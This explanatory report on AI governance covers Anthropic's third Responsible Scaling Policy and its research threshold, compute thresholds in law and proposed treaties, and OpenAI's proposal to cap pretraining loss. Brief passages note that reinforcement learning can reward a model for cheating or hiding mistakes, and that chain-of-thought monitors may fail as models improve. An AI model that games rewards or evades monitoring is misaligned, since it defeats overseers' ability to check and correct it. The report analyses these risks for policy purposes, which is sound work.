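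The threshold for automated research was harder to apply. Under the definition in force at the start of 2026, a model reached it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold, but it was finding the threshold harder to rule out, and the judgment more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that dropped the threshold.

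Anthropic said it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It could add safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same. Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to implement the safeguards for higher levels. RAND, for example, describes a security standard for resisting the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

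Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against weapons misuse, publish a risk report every three to six months and set itself public, nonbinding safety goals. The more demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. Instead of meeting a list of requirements, a developer should now make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as strong.

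Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic's own protection is worse. Anthropic expects that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

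### The argument over the third version

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a blog post. As Williams and Freund summarise the case, if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky stressed that even the existing protections had taken a lot of work, and he thought sufficient regulation was unlikely. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company under that pressure might give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

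Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive on closer reading. They argued that, under the old policy, a company unable to build the promised safeguards would have had to pause, use the exception in the footnote, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted it to claim that it was adding little to the total risk even when that wasn't true. They preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and noted that the company had not lowered any protection already in place.

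They still saw a real loss. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model won't have the same effect. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress, and other companies may copy the weaker promises but not the added transparency. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the commitment to pause was binding.

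The harshest charge is that Anthropic abandoned its line when its models reached it. The timing supports this for the research threshold, which Anthropic removed just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below it. But Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it did so for Opus 4.6. That covered much of what crossing the old threshold would have required. The charge fits the weapons threshold less well, because Anthropic added the promised safeguards before it had proof that they were needed.

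### Would numbers have made the lines brighter?

Vague wording lets a company decide that a model is still below the line. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Google DeepMind 20, and the median was 18. Eight of the 12 companies got 10 per cent or less on whether their thresholds were quantitative. A typical threshold was "meaningful uplift", with no indication of how much uplift is meaningful. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a limit on the share of attempts to bypass its filters that succeed.

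These scores measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, had helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42. But the low marks for numerical thresholds match what happened with biological weapons, where companies had to decide for themselves how much help was too much.

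A model crosses Anthropic's current threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also set a numerical test. It treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold.

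Anthropic had to clarify even this definition repeatedly. In April 2026 it said that the definition referred to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a constant pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In November, people applying the definition reached different conclusions. METR, which had seen a private version of Anthropic's risk report, thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.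 It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Anthropic made that announcement in an amendment to its share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the system card covered a single model, while the announcement was about the pace of research. But an outsider who read only the system card would have thought the line had not been crossed.

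Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this point it plans to carry out ambitious security projects, record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats, and test its models' behaviour more systematically. It must also get an outside review of any risk report from which it removes important information. Some of this work was already under way. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, almost three months early, Anthropic met its goal of building an internal system for finding ways past its filters.

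### Smooth progress, weak tests or weak incentives?

A line can hold even when progress is smooth. A driver's blood alcohol rises smoothly, and police can enforce a limit because they can measure it well. But smooth progress makes poor measurement a bigger problem. Suppose a threshold lies at 50 points on some scale, a test can be wrong by 10 points either way, and each new model gains 5 points. Every model that scores between 40 and 60 is then in doubt, which means about four releases in a row. If one model gained 40 points at once, at most one release would be in doubt, and the same test would usually be good enough.

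There is good evidence that outsiders with no stake in the result are as unsure as the company, as we would expect if weak measurement were the main problem. METR could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the research threshold by July, even with access to private data, and much of that data had several plausible interpretations. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common threshold for biological risk and found the evidence too limited to support a number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no agreement on the best way to model such risks, although the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods.

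If weak incentives were the main problem, companies would keep promises that cost little to fulfil and abandon expensive ones, usually as a threshold came near. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It was unsure about both weapons and automated research, so ambiguity alone can't explain why it treated them differently. It adopted safeguards against weapons misuse while still in doubt, at what it called reasonable cost. It turned the more expensive safeguards for higher levels into recommendations before it had to build them. Anthropic's defence is that one company might be unable to build them, but its old promise already covered that case by requiring a pause if the safeguards were missing.

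Anthropic's declaration in November fits either explanation. Karnofsky had argued that the company would be more honest about thresholds once crossing them no longer threatened its business, and it did declare this one crossed before it had proof. A critic could answer that Anthropic declared it early because doing so would no longer do the business much harm.

A case with a clear test and a burdensome obligation would help show whether the earlier trouble came from measurement or incentives. It was probably measurement if a company stopped when its model crossed the line, and incentives if the company rewrote the rule. The simulated cyberattack could have been such a case, because completing all 32 steps is a fairly clear event. Mythos Preview completed them in 2026, but Anthropic's policy no longer covered cyberattacks, so the result triggered no obligation.

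Another approach would be to let someone who doesn't bear the consequences decide whether a model has crossed the line. If independent evaluators with full access reached firm verdicts where companies had hesitated, incentives would better explain the hesitation. Evaluators don't yet have that independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their October review, which covered another part of the company's risk report. Anthropic did not veto it and removed nothing.

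A company may still take costly steps despite competition. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Crossing the research threshold did not automatically require the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law could also bind Anthropic's rivals, whereas Anthropic can end its own pause whenever it chooses.

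## Can training compute serve as the line?

Anthropic and METR struggled to tell whether the company had crossed its research threshold, partly because there was nothing they could count. Developers can count training compute, and the EU, California and, for a time, the US government have all written FLOP thresholds into their AI rules. But a large number of operations isn't dangerous in itself, so a limit on compute helps only while compute is a good enough guide to what models can do.

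### Counting the operations

As a rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Two go into making the prediction and about four into working out how to adjust each parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers can also estimate the total from their hardware. The formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) multiplies the number of chips by how long they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, so 16,000 of them running at half that speed would take about 56 days to reach Llama's total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and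 colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false report.

The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are within 30 per cent. That is precise enough for most purposes. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a 30 per cent error corresponds to about two months of growth. Few of the capability tests used for thresholds are nearly as precise.

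Another advantage of compute is that developers know it early. Erben and colleagues think a company can usually tell, one to three weeks before the main training run starts, that a model will exceed a threshold. No test of the model is possible at that point. Large runs are also hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that these runs often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, and that only a few companies can make those chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share.

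The count still depends on decisions about what to include. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for failed experiments doesn't count, even if the developer learned a lot from them. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition encourages developers to design models that technically comply with the rule while avoiding its purpose. A regulator can settle these accounting questions in advance, though, without knowing whether a model is dangerous.

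### Where the numbers came from

The main thresholds differ by a factor of 100, and crossing them has very different consequences:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report the training run and its security measures | Revoked in January 2025 |
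| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | The developer must meet transparency rules and report incidents | In force |
| Treaty proposed by MIRI researchers (2025) | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for fine-tuning | Nobody may train the model | Proposal |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed a treaty that would allow training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under monitoring (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Llama 3.1's training compute is above the EU's threshold, below California's, and 38 times the treaty's upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

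The EU's threshold carries the heaviest penalties so far. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

None of these thresholds seems to rest on a claim that models change in some way at that amount of compute. Erben and colleagues think the EU chose 10²⁵ to cover models at least as capable as the most advanced ones when legislators were drafting the Act. The American order set its threshold above the training compute of every model known at the time. The first public model estimated to exceed 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Grok-3 came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

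The Commission has documented its reasoning for a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It looked at eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³, and chose a round number near the bottom of that range. Pretraining loss falls smoothly through all of these values, so powers of ten are focal points rather than natural breaks. The order's drafters set its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its main one, which shows that they did not think a given amount of compute was equally worrying for every kind of model.

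### How a fixed number decays

Developers keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, for example through better model designs and training data. If that compute falls threefold a year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. By then, a new model with that ability would be well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

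Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, and the confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months allows anything from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The choice makes an enormous difference to how long a threshold lasts:

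| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁶ FLOP becomes after three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

A compute threshold may not become outdated at a steady rate either. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Large models gained far more than small ones, and most of the gain came from very few changes. The switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, accounted for 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A threshold might therefore work well for several years and then become outdated within months of a single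 invention.

Companies have mostly used efficiency gains to train better models rather than to save compute, so the most capable models have stayed among those trained with the most compute. A regulator that wants to find the leading models can still look for the largest training runs. But to find every model with a particular dangerous ability, it has to keep lowering the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient.

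### What the count leaves out

Since 2024 developers have also relied more on methods that a count of training compute captures poorly or not at all. Reinforcement learning is part of training, so the EU counts it, but it can greatly improve a model's reasoning with a modest share of the total compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, according to Erben and colleagues. Two models with the same total may now differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it.

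Compute used for reasoning at run time does not count towards any of these thresholds. A model with 405 billion parameters uses roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning, about a fifty-millionth of what it took to train. Letting a model think a thousand times longer can make it much more capable while using very little compute compared with training. Very long reasoning on many tasks at once needs a lot of chips, which offers some protection. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of it might be feasible only in large data centres, which a treaty would already monitor.

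Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates a different gap. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses a further 5 × 10²⁴ to train a small model on its outputs. Only the large model is over the EU's threshold, because the Commission does not count the teacher's compute toward the small model, even though the small model may have much of the teacher's ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways developers can get leading capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute at run time.

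A ban would stop developers from training new teachers above the cap, but existing models could still be used as teachers. The treaty's separate limit on fine-tuning partly addresses this. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For Llama 3.1, 1 per cent would be 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly four times the treaty's limit, but a developer could do a lot of fine-tuning below that limit.

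*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Lowering the thresholds is not an easy fix. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary business and academic work, and found that limits strict enough to block the harmful uses would disrupt many harmless uses.

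### Too many models, or too few

Efficiency gains move dangerous abilities below a fixed threshold, while growing budgets move more models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of public models in April 2025 at about 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. It forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's central projection was about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 were 61 and 528, so the size of the increase is very uncertain, but the number grows quickly in all three scenarios. Both projections use a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones.

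Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ so the Commission could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch AI's projection was about right, even that threshold now covers more models than they wanted, though some of these are older models that may need little attention. They acknowledged that the threshold would need regular updates and suggested reviewing it twice a year.

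People who want the threshold changed have different reasons. Gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it. The regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it, as is any progress society makes in defending itself against a given ability. France and Germany also pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the number without a new law, but in April 2026 it still had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Changing it may be hard in practice because every change benefits some groups and hurts others.

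Regulators could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. That steady number would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But the line is less bright than a fixed compute threshold, because a developer would have to know how much compute its rivals had used. It also can't limit how large models become, because the threshold rises whenever somebody trains a larger one.

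### Would a cap slow the research that erodes it?

A cap on compute might stay effective longer if it also slowed the search for more efficient methods, since researchers need compute for their experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each, Barnett estimated the total operations and the hardware used in the original research, and then assessed how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

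Researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations if they had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half if they had been limited to eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them could still require a lot of hardware. The research behind the transformer used a single machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/25,000 of the treaty's cap for one training run.

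These figures could be off in either direction. Barnett counted only the compute for experiments in the published papers, not for failed attempts or later checks at larger scale. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully and look for ideas that need less of it to test. The study also left out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

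Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute used for experiments was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculated that if this continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, so caps around that level might begin to slow progress. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that a cap on large training runs would stop the research that makes it less effective. A government that wanted the cap to last would have to restrict some of that research too.

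### A filter or a ban?

Most supporters of compute thresholds accept these weaknesses. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, argues that regulators should treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and not as a goal in itself. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise argue that compute should identify which models deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should help decide what safeguards they need. On this view, a threshold can be useful without tracking danger exactly, just as an airport metal detector is useful even though most people who set it off are carrying nothing dangerous.

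The EU AI Act fits this defence fairly well. A model above 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to have the capabilities that justify extra duties, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so mistakes in both directions can be corrected. In practice, the threshold may matter more than the word "presumed" suggests. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that it is the only actual cutoff in an otherwise vague definition, and a regulator with few staff is likely to rely on it.

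The defence is much weaker for a ban. Suppose 100 models are above a threshold, five of them dangerous, and a sixth dangerous model is below it. If the threshold only triggers a review, regulators review 95 harmless models unnecessarily and miss one dangerous model, which they may still find by other means. If it triggers a ban, developers can't build the 95 harmless models, and the sixth dangerous one remains legal. A ban also leaves no later stage for correcting these mistakes, because nobody can test a model that was never trained.

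Supporters of a ban can reply that a review after training may come too late. According to Barnett's 2026 paper, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once it exists, its developer can't easily prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy. If the model could cause a catastrophe, it might be worth preventing 95 harmless ones to stop it. This is a serious argument for stopping some training runs in advance, but it requires a threshold low enough that everything below it is safe, rather than one that is only a rough filter.

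Barnett gives two conditions for a compute cap to work. Advanced models must need large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and models trained below the cap must not be dangerous. Better methods of training across many small sites would undermine the first condition, and gains in efficiency undermine both. A cap set well below the compute needed for a dangerous model can still work for a while. Suppose the first dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, though nobody knows whether that figure is right. A cap at 10²⁴ would leave a thousandfold margin, which would last a little over six years if efficiency improves threefold a year and about 20 months if it improves 60-fold a year.

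Governments could keep the margin by lowering the cap. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel revise the cap whenever a model reaches a given level on broad capability tests with less compute than before. They would not use such tests to trigger the pause itself, because tests can miss unknown dangers. The cap would still depend on these tests, which are imprecise, so they call for a substantial safety margin.

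A falling cap would also soon cover ordinary models. If the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ fell threefold a year, it would be 3.7 × 10²² after three years, below the training compute of all eight small models the Commission examined. Inspectors would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, and many more universities and companies would need permission for routine work.

The alternative is to slow the gains in efficiency, and Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. The treaty would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. This limit is far vaguer than a number of FLOP, since a faster way to multiply matrices could help a weather forecaster as much as an AI company. Inspectors might interview the fairly small group of people able to make important advances, but interviews would help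 little if AI systems could do the research themselves.

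## Can a limit rest on how well a model predicts text?

A limit on training compute gets weaker as developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations. A limit on pretraining loss would not weaken this way, because a model that reached the forbidden loss with a tenth of the usual compute would still break the limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that rival developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss.

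### What the number means

Log-perplexity is another name for pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token, including "chocolate". The tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to "chocolate" and drops the minus sign, does the same for every other token in a long text, and averages the results. A log-perplexity of 0.70 means that the model gives the right next token a typical probability of *e*^(−0.70), or about 50 per cent.

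The average can hide which tokens a model predicts well. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50 per cent scores about 0.7, and so does a model that gives half of them 99 per cent and the other half 25 per cent. In computer code, a closing bracket is often almost certain, while the next step of an algorithm is not. Getting better at the hard tokens probably matters more for what a model can do, but it can lower the average by the same amount as getting better at the easy ones.

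Pretraining loss is a measure that falls between inputs and capabilities. It reflects the quality of the data and methods as well as the amount of compute, but it doesn't show whether the model can complete any particular task. Developers can forecast it from smaller models and check it during training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit. Experiments by Du and colleagues also give some reason to think that loss is a sensible scale for a limit, because models began to score better than chance on two broad exams only once their loss had fallen below a certain level.

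### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki sees most AI techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on an enormous amount of data, so he thinks progress in prediction is the main thing to track. According to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (2026), Pachocki also argues that tests of particular abilities soon stop being useful, while perplexity has stayed informative. OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki published perplexity scores for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training.

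overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values. The probabilities below follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, and the first productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
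| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, expected but not yet seen |

Ten percentage points separate GPT-3.5 from a model that solves open mathematical problems, so even a small error in measurement could matter.

Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. He expects these monitors and other current methods of checking models to work less well as loss falls. But he did not set the first limit or the milestone, and Abu-Fadel notes that he did not explain who would verify compliance.

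The range from 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities, comes closest to offering a place for the limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (David Manheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He also says that developers may not be testing for them yet.

That admission is a good argument for some limit on loss, since such a limit would still work if a dangerous ability arrived before anyone had a test for it. But it gives little reason to set the limit at 0.70. The danger could arrive at 0.72 or at 0.60, and the abilities that appear in between could be harmless. Pachocki extrapolated from earlier gains, which researchers had matched to values of loss only after the models existed. Yudkowsky wrote in a reply, reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that nobody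 had predicted which abilities would appear at which values of loss.

The range contains one conspicuous point, at a log-perplexity of about 0.693. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, so it equals 2 there, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Rivals might converge on a limit of 2 because it is a round number. But it would be only a focal point, and the same model would have a different perplexity on a different text.

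### The bend of February 2026

Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two connected straight lines to his figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

The first of these lines depends on loss, which has fallen unevenly. Loss dropped between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed until GPT-5.2 almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Don't Worry About the Vase infers that OpenAI's progress over those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

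One explanation for the bend is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative should have to be more convincing. The figures are compatible with it. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, or about 0.04 a year, which is twice METR's earlier slope rather than seven times it.

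The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. The text is all code, and developers have been training recent models more heavily on code, so those models could look better on this test than they would on ordinary prose. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer makes fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and a chart that didn't correct for this would understate the progress between those two models.

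In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked Ord's worry about code by measuring open-weight models' loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses rose and fell together closely. This makes code a less likely explanation for the bend, though OpenAI's models could differ from the open ones.

In a note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research, its staff also tried to explain why loss shows a bend when two broad indices of ability do not. They suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a model taking an ability test can write thousands of tokens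 before it answers. A model could therefore be much better at single predictions without gaining as much from writing at length.

These explanations matter for how soon a limit would apply. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the recent pace, in about a year and a half at the average pace since GPT-4, and in almost three years at METR's earlier slope. Pachocki thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. But none of the explanations helps to place the limit, because the bend is the date when one company's loss began to fall faster. Another company's loss could pass through the same values without changing pace.

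### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he gives three reasons why loss would make a poor limit by itself, the first being that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

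oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures Kaplan used, which set OpenAI's loss values beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Letting a model reason for longer doesn't lower its measured loss, so a limit on loss wouldn't restrict those gains either.

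Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula based on loss and release date predicted the models' scores on the Epoch index well. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, with a confidence interval for the remaining speed of 35 to 75 per cent of the original. Ivanov points out that halving the speed could still be worthwhile, but isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' models.

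It may be too optimistic even for open models, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Kaplan also raises this objection. A cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating or for hiding a mistake, so a rule meant to give safety researchers time could make their work harder.

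If gw's account is right, OpenAI's recent history gives some idea of what a cap on loss might do. The company's loss barely moved for about two years, though not by choice. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning took its models from GPT-4o's score to o3's, and unused pretraining research accumulated. When the obstacle disappeared, loss fell faster than ever. Lorica similarly notes that companies could use the time under a cap to find better training methods (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

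Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which is a partial answer. A second limit could cover what post-training adds. But that limit would have to rest on tests of ability, whose results are uncertain and which he hoped to rely on less.

### Tokens and tricks

Kaplan also objects that developers could change the number without changing what the model can do, for example by altering the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. Under a cap, companies would want a high loss instead of the usual low one, and a high loss is easier to produce. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

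Much smaller tricks would be enough. Suppose a developer takes a model with a loss of 0.70 and trains it to give the correct token a probability of one in a million, one time in a hundred. Those tokens add about 0.14 to the average, so the reported loss rises to 0.83. An inspector who looked at individual tokens would notice this quickly. It would be harder to object to a company that left some kinds of code out of pretraining and taught them to the model after the loss was measured.

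In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity very easy to game for this reason. Manheim agreed that deliberately sabotaging performance on a known dataset would be trivial, but thought most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate.

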